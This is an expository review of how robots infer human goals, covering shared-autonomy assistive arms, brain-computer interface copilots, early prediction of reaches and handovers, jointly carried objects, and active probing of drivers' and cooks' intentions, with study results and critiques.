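Javdani and colleagues' robot updates its belief from the joystick commands alone. Otherwise, its own movements could quickly increase its confidence. In the cup-and-bowl example, suppose the person pushes left once and the robot adds a leftward movement. Many programs save computation by using only the gripper's starting and current positions. Such a program would count two leftward movements and raise the cup's probability from 0.881 to 0.982. After one more leftward movement by the robot, the probability would be 0.998, although the person has pushed only once.

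The shortcut is correct only when the person's commands alone produced the motion. Judging each command from the gripper's position at the time removes the robot's movements from the evidence, but those movements still affect the person's commands. The model assumes that people give the same commands they would give without assistance, so if the robot overshoots and the person pushes right to correct it, the robot counts the push as evidence for the bowl. Dragan and Srinivasa found a related effect when their predictor identified the goal less reliably in the aggressive mode, because people moved less precisely when the robot was doing most of the work.

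### Three experiments

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with predict-then-act in three user studies. The blending baseline in two of them came from Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013).

In the grasping study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were faster and used less joystick input with the hindsight method, and the advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with blending. But they felt more in control with blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the hindsight method. With so few people, this preference for blending could be chance, but the researchers had expected people to prefer the hindsight method. One participant recognised that the hindsight method was faster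 but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

In the recordings, some people who liked the hindsight method let the arm do most of the moving and intervened only to steer it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements when given the same assistance. For one of them, these movements would have clashed with the commands even if the robot had known the true goal, because it was taking a route to the object that this person didn't want. This person still finished faster with that assistance.

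The feeding study used the arm with the fork and its three joystick modes. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each participant tried to line the fork up with one of three bites, five times with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, the hindsight method, and a fully autonomous robot that picked a bite itself.

Blending assisted only 31 per cent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping, whereas people using the hindsight method finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds on average. Blending was not measurably better than no help on success, time or the number of mode switches. The hindsight method was better than both on all three, and 8 of the 22 people never switched modes while using it. It also had the highest average success rate, slightly above the autonomous robot's, because people could correct small errors in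 the camera's estimate of where the bite was. However, the robot kept pulling the fork back towards the wrong spot as they did so, and the researchers suggest that it should detect this kind of struggle and help less.

The baseline partly explains the size of the gap. In this experiment, blending measured confidence by distance, so it gave no help while the fork was far from the plate, however clear the person's commands were. A version that measured confidence from the robot's belief about the goal might have started helping sooner.

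In the third experiment, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB worked side by side on four boxes on a table. The person tied a ribbon round each box and HERB stamped each one. They couldn't easily work on the same box at once, so HERB had to infer which box the person was going for and choose another. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two for not following directions. One version of the robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The predict-then-act version waited until one box had a 50 per cent probability of being the person's goal, then committed to a different box without checking again. The hindsight version kept adjusting to the person.

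| Measure | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

The study counted a collision whenever the robot's gripper came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand. The hindsight robot was the only one that never collided, and people spent 0.46 seconds waiting for it, compared with 1.62 seconds for the fixed robot. But it was the slowest, because the other two robots' destinations were set before they started to move, which let them use a better motion planner. Collisions affected participants' ratings of the robot, but the method made no further difference.

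### Speed against control

In the feeding study, as in the grasping study, people felt less in control with every increase in autonomy. But this time they ranked the hindsight method above blending, seemingly because the hard part of the task came earlier. To grasp a cup, the person steered the hand close to it, and by then the robot was confident enough to take over the rotation. To spear a bite, the person first had to turn the fork downwards, which meant cycling through the modes while the robot was still unsure. People accepted less control when the robot helped with this tedious part, but resented help that came after it. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me".

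Earlier studies disagreed about how much autonomy people prefer. A study by You and Hauser found that people preferred a fully autonomous mode for a difficult planning problem in simulation, while Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control when using an assistive arm to pick things up. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the disagreement to differences in task difficulty. In their own study, people's preferences mostly followed the time saved, with a correlation of 0.66, but on easy tasks where the robot predicted the goal correctly, some people chose the slower mode because they felt more in control.

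People in the feeding study cared about more than speed. The autonomous robot was the fastest of the four control methods. On average, participants still ranked it below steering with no help, though that difference could be chance. Many complained that they couldn't choose what to eat, and one wrote that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Reactions to missed bites also depended on the control method. Five of the eight people who saw the autonomous robot miss a bite criticised the algorithm, while only two of the 19 who missed one while steering without help commented on their own performance. People did not blame the algorithm for misses with either form of shared control.

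The robot and the person can also adapt to each other. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that guides the person towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against the person's preference, while trying to keep their trust. During the task, the robot learns how willing the person is to change course in response to it. The hindsight method instead assumes that the person's goal is fixed and that only the robot adjusts. A robot that steers people away from what they wanted for the sake of efficiency, however, needs to be right about what counts as efficient, and the disagreements over routes in the grasping study show that it could easily be wrong.

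### Learned assistance

The hindsight arm needed a hand-written list of goals and a hand-written cost function, and blending needed a hand-chosen rule for how α depends on confidence. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 learn some of these parts from data.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) also blends two commands but trains a neural network to set the weight. One part of the network updates a belief about the goal. The other uses that belief and the current situation to choose how much of the movement comes from the person and how much from an expert policy. Training by trial and error replaces the hand-set threshold, and the method does not need a predefined set of goals. The jug problem should also be less severe, because the training can penalise mixtures that turn out badly.

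Other methods help without predicting the goal. One approach, based on diffusion models, adds random noise to the person's command, then removes it using a model trained on expert demonstrations. The result lies between what the person did and what an expert would have done, and more noise moves it closer to the expert. Removing noise normally takes many small steps, which is slow for a machine responding to a joystick. *FlashBack* (2025) does it in one step, using a faster type of model distilled from a diffusion model. Its demonstrations contain no information about goals. In tests that included a simulated lunar lander and plugging in a charger, participants succeeded more often and finished faster with *FlashBack* than without it.

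Correcting each command in this way suits tasks that are difficult because they require precision, such as inserting a plug. It needs no list of objects and no cost function. However, the correction always pulls the command towards what the demonstrators did, even when the person wants to do something else. FlashBack claims that its method preserves the user's intent, but faster and more frequent success is only indirect evidence for that, since the user and the demonstrators wanted the same outcome in its tasks.

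Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, let a robot work with explicit goals without a fixed list. Designers use them to propose what a person might be trying to do in a scene the robot has never encountered. *Casper* (2025) applies them to assistive teleoperation, and *I See What You Want* (2026) infers intentions at several levels from the visual history of the operator's control. Fu and colleagues note that earlier shared-autonomy systems mostly limited goals to places in space or to behaviours the robot had already seen, whereas goals in their system can be subtasks such as "open the oven".

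Pretrained models can also generate the robot's movement. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion, and *SAPS* (2026) blends the output of one with a person's teleoperation. This is close to Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 formula, with the pretrained model in place of P. *Assistron* instead feeds the person's commands into the model's process for generating movement, and identifies the phases of the task where the person needs to step in. This concentrates the person's effort where the model is likely to fail, while the hindsight arm spreads its help over the whole movement.

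Some of the newer work instead tries to make the joystick less tedious. Mode switching was much of what made the fork hard to use, and Herlant and colleagues had already automated it in 2016 by calculating when a switch would save time. SAPS describes a later system, LAMS, that uses a language model to make that decision.

### Brain signals, wheelchairs and homes

None of the participants in the feeding study had a disability, although the arm is a commercial assistive device and eating is among the tasks that matter most to its users. Able-bodied volunteers with five minutes' practice may want different help from the arm than people who use it every day. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the control channels available to people with motor impairments as slow, noisy and tiring, which strengthens the case for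 assistance. It also warns that people can feel disempowered and vulnerable when a fully autonomous device misreads their goal.

Brain–computer interfaces are an extreme case of a noisy channel. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, recorded brain activity through electrodes in a cap and decoded it into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. A separate program, the copilot, inferred the person's goal from camera images and helped complete the movement. Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and used the arm to move four blocks to set positions.

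All four participants were faster with the AI copilot, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. His performance improved almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, a publisher's release on the same study.

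The comparison shows that the person and the copilot together can do something the person could not do alone, but it's less clear how much the person contributed. With four blocks and a few set positions, the camera-equipped program has few possibilities to choose between, so even a rough signal from the brain could be enough to select one. That may be what a user needs, but it makes the task a weak test of how well the program would infer goals in a cluttered kitchen. The reported gains are in speed and task completion, so they don't show whether participants felt they were moving the arm themselves.

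Studies involving people with severe disabilities have mostly been small and early. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) describes a control framework for shared autonomy and reports a trial with three wheelchair users, who used a gamepad with larger buttons and a joystick like the one on a wheelchair. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen (2025) asked people with severe impairments of the arms and torso about a design in which the user selects objects by looking at them, including its everyday usability and which tasks they would want it for. Participants without impairments then tried the physical system. These were Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden human operator stands in for some of the machine's abilities, so they are much more informative about what people want from shared control than about how well a robot infers goals.

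A person's preferred balance between speed and control may also depend on their injury, the task and how tired they are. For this reason, an exploratory study described in Northwestern University's *Shared Control* let participants with and without spinal cord injuries set the balance themselves. They gave spoken instructions to adjust the function that divides control between them and the robot. The robot then doesn't have to infer the preference, but it still has to infer the goal.

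Trials in people's homes are rarer still. Many people already use wheelchair-mounted arms every day, but *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that relatively few newer systems have been used repeatedly at home. In the paper's extended home trial, the user controlled a mobile robot with an arm through wearable sensors that pick up the electrical activity of muscles, including activity linked to movements the person can no longer make. The tasks covered personal care, household jobs and tasks the user chose. User-chosen tasks can test a robot's list of goals in a way that a laboratory study where every participant reaches for one of three objects can't, because in the laboratory the experimenters write both the list and the task.

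## How early can a robot recognise a reach or a handover?

A robot working across a table from someone has to infer their goal from how they move, without the steady stream of commands that an assistive arm receives from its user. A reach across a workbench usually lasts only one to two and a half seconds. If the robot needs half a second to start moving, it has to choose its own destination while the person's hand is still moving.

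### What the start of a reach shows

A well-known model by Flash and Hogan assumes that the hand moves between two points as smoothly as possible, which means with the least jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). For a straight reach that starts and ends at rest, the share of the distance covered is

10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵

where τ is the share of the time that has passed. Suppose a person could be reaching for either of two cups that stand 28 centimetres apart, and both reaches would take the same time. The last column shows how far apart the hand would be in the two cases.

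| Time passed | Distance covered | Gap between the two possible hand positions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1.6 cm |
| 43% | 37% | 10 cm |
| 60% | 68% | 19 cm |
| 80% | 94% | 26 cm |

A gap of 1.6 centimetres can easily be smaller than the ordinary variation between one reach and the next. A robot can therefore infer little about the target from the hand's position in the first fifth of a reach, but a lot by the middle. To identify the target more reliably early on, it has to use the shape of the whole movement, or signals that start before the hand moves.

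### Comparing a reach with recorded ones

The most direct method is to record many reaches to each target and find which set a new movement most resembles. The robot still uses Bayes' rule, but it estimates the probability of the movement under each goal from the recordings, whereas inverse planning derives it from a cost function.

Mainprice and Berenson (2013), in *Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation Planning Using Early Prediction of Human Motion*, used a depth camera to record 25 reaches to each of eight places on a table. For each target, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the position of the pelvis and the joint angles of the torso and arm. They classified each reach using models fitted to the other reaches. They classified half of the reaches correctly after 43 per cent of the motion, and 92 per cent of the reaches correctly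 after 80 per cent of the motion.

Their robot can plan around several possible targets at once. It divides the space above the table into small cubes and, for each cube, adds up the probabilities of all the targets the person would reach through it to get to. If the left cup has a probability of 0.7 and the middle cup 0.2, and the person's arm would cross a cube on the way to either, that cube gets 0.9 and the robot avoids it. In a simulation with two cups and a recorded human reach, the robot switched to the free cup at the fourth of 20 planning steps. When it considered only the person's current position, it switched at the thirteenth. But each step took about half a second to compute, so all 20 would have taken about ten seconds, far longer than a reach.

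A mixture model of this kind also ignores the order in which the postures occur. *Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion for Cooperative Human-Robot Manipulation Tasks* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2015) describes a program that keeps the order by storing the average posture and its spread at each moment of the reach. The program stretches or compresses time to line up a new reach with the stored ones, then averages the evidence over the frames so far. Averaging stops a second of nearly identical frames from counting as 120 independent observations. The program took about 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough to keep up with the motion-capture cameras, which recorded a frame every 8.3 milliseconds.

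They then tested the program live, with a robot that had to put parts into a bin the person was not using. The robot started moving towards a fixed waiting point, and 417 milliseconds into the person's reach the program chose the bin the person was most likely reaching for. It was right in 80 per cent of 20 trials with the bins in a line and 70 per cent of 20 trials with the bins spread over two dimensions. The person in the trials had also provided the recorded reaches, so the results don't show how well the robot would work with someone new.

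In *Unsupervised Early Prediction of Human Reaching for Human-robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, Luo, Hayne and Berenson (2018) had the robot build its library of reaches during the work, so that it could handle people new to it. When a finished reach resembles an existing group, the program updates that group. Otherwise it starts a new one, so nobody has to label the reaches. In the first experiment, five people touched one of two coloured pads while a robot reached for a pad of its own. In the second, 13 people moved a cylinder, with a ball balanced on top, to one of six regions.

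| Study | Possible targets | Accuracy at each share of the reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mainprice and Berenson | 8 on a table | 50% at 43%, about 80% at 60%, 92% at 80% |
| Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah | 4 in a line, from 3 starting places | 73% at 20%, 90% at 43%, 96% at 60%, 98% at 80% |
| Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah | 4 in a grid | 80% at 17%, 90% at 54% |
| Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah | 9 in a grid, with knowledge of the task order | 71% at 44%, 79% at 60%, 90% at 80% |
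| Luo and colleagues | 2 pads | 70% at about 21%, nearly 100% at about 43% |
| Luo and colleagues | 6 regions | 70% at about 45%, 90% at about 95% |

Luo and colleagues reported 70 per cent after 0.5 seconds with two pads. With six regions, they reported 70 per cent after 1.0 second and 90 per cent after 2.1 seconds. The shares in the table are these times divided by the average length of a reach, which was 2.3 seconds with two pads and 2.2 seconds with six regions.

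In every row, accuracy rises with the share of the reach observed. Besides the algorithm, the rows differ in the number and spacing of targets, and only Luo and colleagues tested on people new to the program. With six regions, the program reached 90 per cent accuracy only when an average reach was almost over. After the first tenth of a second, its guesses were worse than chance in both experiments, with 106 of 300 correct for two pads and 86 of 780 for six regions.

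Knowledge of the task can help a robot predict the target early in a reach. If a worker always fetches the bearing after the casing, the robot can start with a high prior for the bearing's bin. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah simulated such priors for the 12 combinations of starting place and target in their first layout. Priors that were right at least 30 per cent of the time improved the predictions, mostly early in the reach. Priors that were right 10 or 20 per cent of the time were better than random guessing, which would be right 8 per cent of the time, but they made the predictions worse because the program gave them more weight than good evidence from the arm.

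### Learning costs, joint movements and many futures

A classifier can only choose among the movements in its library. Inverse optimal control instead uses the recordings to learn a cost function. The designer lists features of a movement that might matter, such as its length, its smoothness and how close it comes to a partner. The computer then searches for weights that give the recorded reaches a lower cost than the alternatives. If people regularly take a longer route to stay clear of a partner's arm, closeness must have a large enough weight to outweigh the extra length.

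Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2015), in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, used the learned costs to plan the reach of a simulated human body with 23 degrees of freedom, and replanned it as the partner moved. They report that this beat their baseline methods and also worked on tasks similar to the recorded ones. The method forecasts how someone will reach for a given target. To find the target, a robot would have to plan a reach to every candidate and compare each with the observed movement, which again requires the computation that inverse planning does.

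Probabilistic movement primitives describe a whole movement with a small set of weights on smooth, overlapping curves. Demonstrations of the movement give each weight an average and a spread, and show which weights vary together. Luo and colleagues describe a system by Maeda and colleagues that learned the person's and the robot's movements together, so that the first part of one could be used to predict the other. Suppose that in the demonstrations the person's hand and the robot's gripper both finished 100 centimetres above the floor on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a correlation of 0.9. If a new reach is heading for 110 centimetres, the best estimate for the gripper is 100 + 0.9 × 10, or 109 centimetres, and its standard deviation falls to 4.4 centimetres. This calculation gives the robot its own movement directly, but only for joint tasks that somebody has demonstrated.

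A neural network can learn to predict the target of a reach by training on movement unrelated to the task. Bütepage, Kjellström and Kragic (2017), in *Anticipating many futures*, trained one on 90 minutes of arbitrary upper-body movement. It uses the last 1.7 seconds of motion to predict a range of possible movements for the next 1.7 seconds. The program then infers the target by checking which object the predicted hand positions approach. With four targets and no training on reaches to them, it was right 89 per cent of the time after a fifth of the reach, and 99 per cent of the time after 43 per cent of the reach. Extending the hand's current line of motion gave the right target 53 and 79 per cent of the time at the same points.

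These figures depend on how the person reaches. In a second test with two targets, Bütepage and colleagues compared direct reaches with "legible" ones, in which the person exaggerates the path to make the goal obvious. For the target on the far side of the body from the reaching arm, the program was right 74 per cent of the time after a fifth of a legible reach, but only 18 per cent after a fifth of a direct one, when it mostly predicted the other target. The test used only five recordings of each kind, but it suggests that early predictions may be less reliable in factory work, where people have little reason to exaggerate.

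### Eyes, muscles and motion sensors

*Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* points out that gaze can provide evidence of intent before the arm moves. In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) used gaze to guide a robot that made fruit smoothies. Customers wore eye-tracking glasses, looked at a menu of 12 fruits and asked aloud for one at a time. The program predicted the next fruit from how many times the customer glanced at each item, how long the first glance lasted, how long they looked in total and which item they looked at last. In earlier recordings of people ordering sandwiches, the same kind of program predicted requests about 1.8 seconds before the person spoke, with 76 per cent accuracy.

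The robot planned a movement when its confidence reached 0.36 and carried out part of the plan at 0.43, going further the more confident it was. It did not grasp a fruit until the customer had asked for it. With 24 participants, 55.83 per cent of 120 predictions were right, compared with 8 to 13 per cent for guessing. Eight of the 53 failures happened because the customer had not looked at any fruit, and in another 18 the customer had looked only at other fruits. When the glasses registered a glance at the right fruit, accuracy was 77.5 per cent.

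The time from the request to the grasp averaged 5.40 seconds after a correct prediction and 7.41 after a wrong one. A robot that waited for the request took 8.80 seconds. Even wrong predictions saved time, partly because many were for a neighbouring fruit and brought the arm close to the right one. Eight people said they preferred the anticipating robot, and two preferred the one that waited. One of those two found it "freaky" that the robot could almost guess what they wanted. An early movement might also influence an undecided customer's choice, in which case the robot would have helped cause the choice it predicted.

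Muscles become electrically active slightly before the limb moves, and electrodes on the skin can detect this. Tortora, Michieletto and colleagues (2019), in *Fast human motion prediction for human-robot collaboration with wearable interfaces*, fitted four people with armbands on the upper arm and forearm that contained muscle electrodes and motion sensors. The participants moved their hand 15 centimetres in one of four directions, and a robot in a separate workspace copied them. The program identified the correct direction 94.3 per cent of the time, on average 160 milliseconds after the movement began. In offline tests, adding the muscle signals raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points over the motion sensors alone. But the researchers trained the program separately on each person, and muscle signals change with fatigue, so a model trained in the morning might do worse by the end of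 a shift.

Motion sensors alone do not give as early a warning as gaze does, but they keep working when the camera's view is dark or blocked. Kahanowich and Sintov (2023), in *Learning Human-arm Reaching Motion Using IMU in Human-Robot Collaboration*, strapped two motion sensors to the arm and trained a neural network to predict where the wrist would end up. The output is a point in space, so the robot needs no list of targets. They report high success rates with people whose data was not in the training set. But the sensors include a compass, so the method assumes that the person always faces the workspace from roughly the same direction.

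### When to commit

Tortora and colleagues' program accumulates evidence from the start of each reach. It decides on a direction when the second most likely one has less than a twentieth of the probability of the first, or when the total evidence passes a second limit. It therefore decides quickly when a reach is unambiguous. The designer sets both limits, and stricter ones give later and more accurate decisions. With eight directions, the average decision came after 0.38 seconds with 80.5 per cent accuracy, 0.57 seconds with 86.4 per cent, or 0.71 seconds with 89.9 per cent, depending on the limits.

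The right setting depends on the price of a mistake. If t is the time to a decision, p the accuracy and C the time lost in correcting a wrong guess, the expected delay is

t + (1 − p) C

A wrong guess might delay the robot by one second in a workplace where the arm only has to turn round, and by five seconds in one where it has to put down a part and fetch a different one.

| Decision after | Accuracy | Expected delay if C = 1 s | Expected delay if C = 5 s |
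|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 s | 80.5% | 0.58 s | 1.36 s |
| 0.57 s | 86.4% | 0.71 s | 1.25 s |
| 0.71 s | 89.9% | 0.81 s | 1.21 s |

The earliest decision is best when a correction takes less than three seconds, and the latest is best when it takes more than four.

The smoothie robot is an extreme case, because its wrong guesses wasted less time than waiting did. In assisted grasping, Dragan and Srinivasa found that wrong predictions were a serious problem. The calculation also leaves out injuries and collisions, which can't be measured in seconds. When a robot chooses its destination to avoid the person's, a wrong guess can send it straight into the person's path. In the six-region experiment of Luo and colleagues, the robot got in the person's way in 36 of 780 trials before the conflict resolved itself. In four more, the person kept moving back and forth to avoid the arm, the robot kept changing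 its prediction in response, and the person could not finish. The program also formed a separate group for reaches in which people had hesitated because of the robot.

A robot can limit the effect of a wrong prediction by making first movements that are useful for several targets, as the hindsight arm and the robot that went to a waiting point did. It can also start slowly or stay out of the shared space at first. Waiting then delays the task less, so the robot can use a stricter threshold for the part of the movement that could hit someone.

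### Taking an object from a person's hand

In a handover the robot moves to the same place as the person's hand, so it has to get closer to the person than in any of the experiments above. First it has to recognise the offer, because a person who moves a cup towards the robot might be handing it over, putting it down on the table or just gesturing with it. An object in the hand, a look at the robot and a hand that stops in mid-air with nothing underneath all suggest an offer, and together they are better evidence than any one alone. The stop is probably the clearest sign, but it comes last. If the robot waits for it, the person is left holding the object out, but if the robot acts earlier, on the direction of the hand, it will sometimes reach for a cup that nobody was offering.

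Then the robot has to estimate where and when the object will arrive. The smooth-reach model gives a simple estimate because it assumes the hand moves fastest exactly halfway through the reach, in both time and distance. If the hand's speed peaks after 0.5 seconds and 30 centimetres, the hand should reach the handover point 0.5 seconds later, another 30 centimetres along the same line. In practice, people often spend longer slowing down than speeding up, particularly when they are being careful, so the hand may arrive later than predicted. Kahanowich and Sintov mention a system by Nemlekar and colleagues that estimates the handover point from the person's behaviour and motion. Kahanowich and Sintov's own prediction of the wrist's destination would serve the same purpose.

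A robot also has to predict further ahead so that it is free when the person offers an object. In *Probabilistic human action prediction and wait-sensitive planning for responsive human-robot collaboration*, Hawkins, Vo and colleagues (2015) treat the start and end of each step in a task as uncertain. Their system updates its estimates of these times as it detects the person's actions, and uses them to predict when the person will reach a step that may need the robot's help.

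Finally, the robot has to grip the object without gripping the person's fingers. In one method that Kahanowich and Sintov describe, the robot classifies from camera images how the person is holding the object and plans its approach accordingly. If someone holds a mug by its handle, the gripper can come from the opposite side. If the hand covers most of the object, as it would with a small screw, there may be no safe grasp, and the robot would do better to hold out a tray. The hand also keeps moving, so a grasp that was clear when the robot planned it may be blocked half a second later, and the robot has to keep checking until its fingers close.

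When a robot hands over an object, it uses the force on its wrist to judge when to let go. A half-kilogram bottle pulls on the wrist with about 4.9 newtons. If the reading falls to 1 newton and stays there, the person is carrying about 80 per cent of the weight, and the robot can open its gripper. A brief dip could be just a knock from below, so a robot that let go at the first change in force would sometimes drop the bottle.

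### Carrying something together

When a person and a robot hold the same object, such as the ends of a table, its movement depends on both of them, so the robot has to infer the person's intentions mainly from the force they apply and the object's velocity. Multiplying the two gives the power the person is putting in. If the table moves forward at 0.2 metres a second and the person pushes forward with 10 newtons, they add 2 watts, which suggests that they want to keep going or speed up. If they pull back with the same force, they take out 2 watts, which suggests that they want to slow down or that the robot is going too fast.

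The robot has to subtract the force that comes from the object. A 5-kilogram load that speeds up at 1 metre per second squared takes 5 newtons to accelerate, whatever the person wants. The robot also has to allow for its own pushing, since a person who resists an unexpected shove from the robot produces much the same reading as one who wants to turn back. This is harder than the joystick arm's problem, because that robot could separate the person's commands from its own movements, while here one sensor measures the result of both.

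A simple controller avoids guessing by making its end of the object move as if it were light and in a thick liquid, at a speed proportional to the person's push. With a resistance of 50 newtons for each metre per second, a steady push of 10 newtons moves it at 0.2 metres a second. High resistance helps to place a table precisely but makes it tiring to carry across a room. So the robot still benefits from inferring whether the person is carrying or placing the table, and it can lower the resistance when force, velocity and acceleration all point the same way.

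Even with perfect sensors, a robot helping to carry a long table can't tell from the person's first sideways push whether they want to move the whole table sideways or swing it round to face a doorway. The robot should walk sideways in the first case and hold its end nearly still in the second. If it wrongly holds still, the person will feel the table resist and push harder. If it wrongly steps sideways, the table will miss the doorway. A small, slow step leaves both options open while the next half-second of force shows which one the person meant.

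## When should a robot act to make a person reveal a goal?

A robot that only watches has to wait for the person to do something informative, which can take up much of the task. For example, someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing a batter. In the cup-and-bowl example, the robot learns nothing from a hand that keeps moving straight ahead. On a road, a driver may never do anything informative without prompting, because attentive and distracted drivers both hold a steady speed when nothing is in their way.

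A robot can learn a person's goal sooner by probing, which means acting to make the person reveal it. The arm that used hindsight optimisation never did this. To choose a probe, a robot has to compare how much each possible action would reveal and weigh that against the action's drawbacks.

### How much a response would reveal

Expected information gain is the robot's uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty it would have after seeing the person's next action:

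gain = H(b) − Σ P(a) H(b after a)

H is the entropy of the belief b, and the sum runs over every action a the person might take. With logarithms to base 2, entropy comes in bits, and two equally likely goals make exactly 1 bit. The probabilities from the cup-and-bowl example with β = 1 give these values:

| Person's next move | Probability of the move | Probability of the cup afterwards | Uncertainty left |
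|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.326 | 0.881 | 0.53 bits |
| Straight | 0.348 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Right | 0.326 | 0.119 | 0.53 bits |

The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal. After it watches the next move, an average of 0.69 bits remains, weighted by the probability of each move, so the robot gains about 0.31 bits on average by watching. If a tall jug stands in front of the hand, the person has to go left around it to reach either object. Each move then has the same probability under both goals, so watching can't change the robot's belief and the gain is zero.

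The robot can raise the gain by moving the gripper forward until the cup is directly to the left and the bowl directly to the right, so that the person has no reason to push straight ahead. If the person then pushes only left or right, with the same costs as before, the push points to the true goal 88 per cent of the time and the gain rises to 0.47 bits. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Once the cup has a probability of 0.982, the original position offers only about 0.025 bits.

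Inverse planning requires a model of how a person acts in a given situation. Probing also requires the model to predict how the person will react to the robot, and errors in those predictions can make a useless probe look informative.

### A car that tests other drivers

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated automated car the ability to act in ways that reveal whether another driver is attentive or distracted, and the same calculation works for goals.

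The researchers first learned a reward function for human driving from people's behaviour in a simulator. It covered speed, staying in lane and avoiding other cars. To model a distracted driver, they lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. For each plan the car might follow over the next few moments, the program worked out how each kind of driver would best respond, assuming the driver knew the plan in advance. It scored each plan by adding the expected fall in entropy to a weighted reward for ordinary safe driving, chose the plan with the highest score, carried out the first step and planned again.

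| Situation | What the car did | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on a highway | Nudged towards the other lane | Slowed down or sped up to keep clear | Held speed |
| Ahead of the other car on a highway | Braked slightly | Slowed and kept a distance | Let the gap shrink |
| At an intersection | Inched forward | Slowed or stopped | Kept going |

The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. A passive version of the car, which only avoided collisions and updated its belief from what it saw, stayed in its lane or waited at the intersection and learned little. In simulation, it sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, and vice versa.

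Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against both versions in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. Averaged over the active and passive cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were closer to the truth for both groups. When it learned that the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or reversed to make room at the intersection.

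The averages leave a lot of doubt about any one driver. The experimenters also created the two states with instructions and a phone, while real inattention comes in more than two kinds. Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that the car estimated the driver's state better, not that it drove better as a result. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car used what it learned by probing to do better overall than one that learned passively.

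### Leaving the revealing step to the person

A nudge towards another lane is a detour from the car's own task. In a shared task, the robot may be able to choose helpful actions that are also revealing. In their 2026 study, Ghose and colleagues look for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. They score each situation by how much the goals disagree:

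M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i is the probability of each next action under goal i, D measures the difference between two such sets of probabilities, and the sum covers every pair of goals. One choice of D is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the cup and bowl, that is half of (0.496 + 0 + 0.496), or 0.496. Behind the jug, it is zero. A situation counts as a critical decision point when its score passes a threshold.

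Unlike information gain, this score does not depend on the robot's belief. It is still 0.496 when the robot is 98 per cent sure that the goal is the cup. A program can therefore calculate it once for every place on a map, but a robot that used it alone could waste effort separating goals it had already ruled out.

The robot searches ahead to get to such a point. In the cooking task, the person and the robot take turns, and the robot builds a tree of possible futures four actions deep. It considers only the five most likely actions at each step, so it scores at most 625 futures. The score favours general actions, which fit many recipes, but gives ten times as much weight to actions that should change the robot's belief about the dish. The robot takes the first action on the best branch, watches what the person does, updates its belief and builds a new tree.

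Actions that serve several possible goals keep the robot useful when its guess is wrong, and they also help reveal the person's goal. When the robot completes a shared step, the person sooner has to do something specific to one goal. If the likely dishes are oatmeal and a parfait, the robot can fetch a spoon, which both need. The cook is then left to fetch either salt or sugar, and that choice indicates the dish.

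Ghose and colleagues tested each half of the score alone. Using only generality, the robot predicted the dish well but took many unnecessary steps. Using only the belief term, it wasted fewer steps but predicted the dish poorly. The poor prediction is odd because the belief term was meant to gather information, and it suggests that much of the probing came from using up the shared steps.

The main test used 30 simulated recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when neither partner wasted a turn.

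| Robot | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which helps with the likeliest dish and does not probe | 11.0 |

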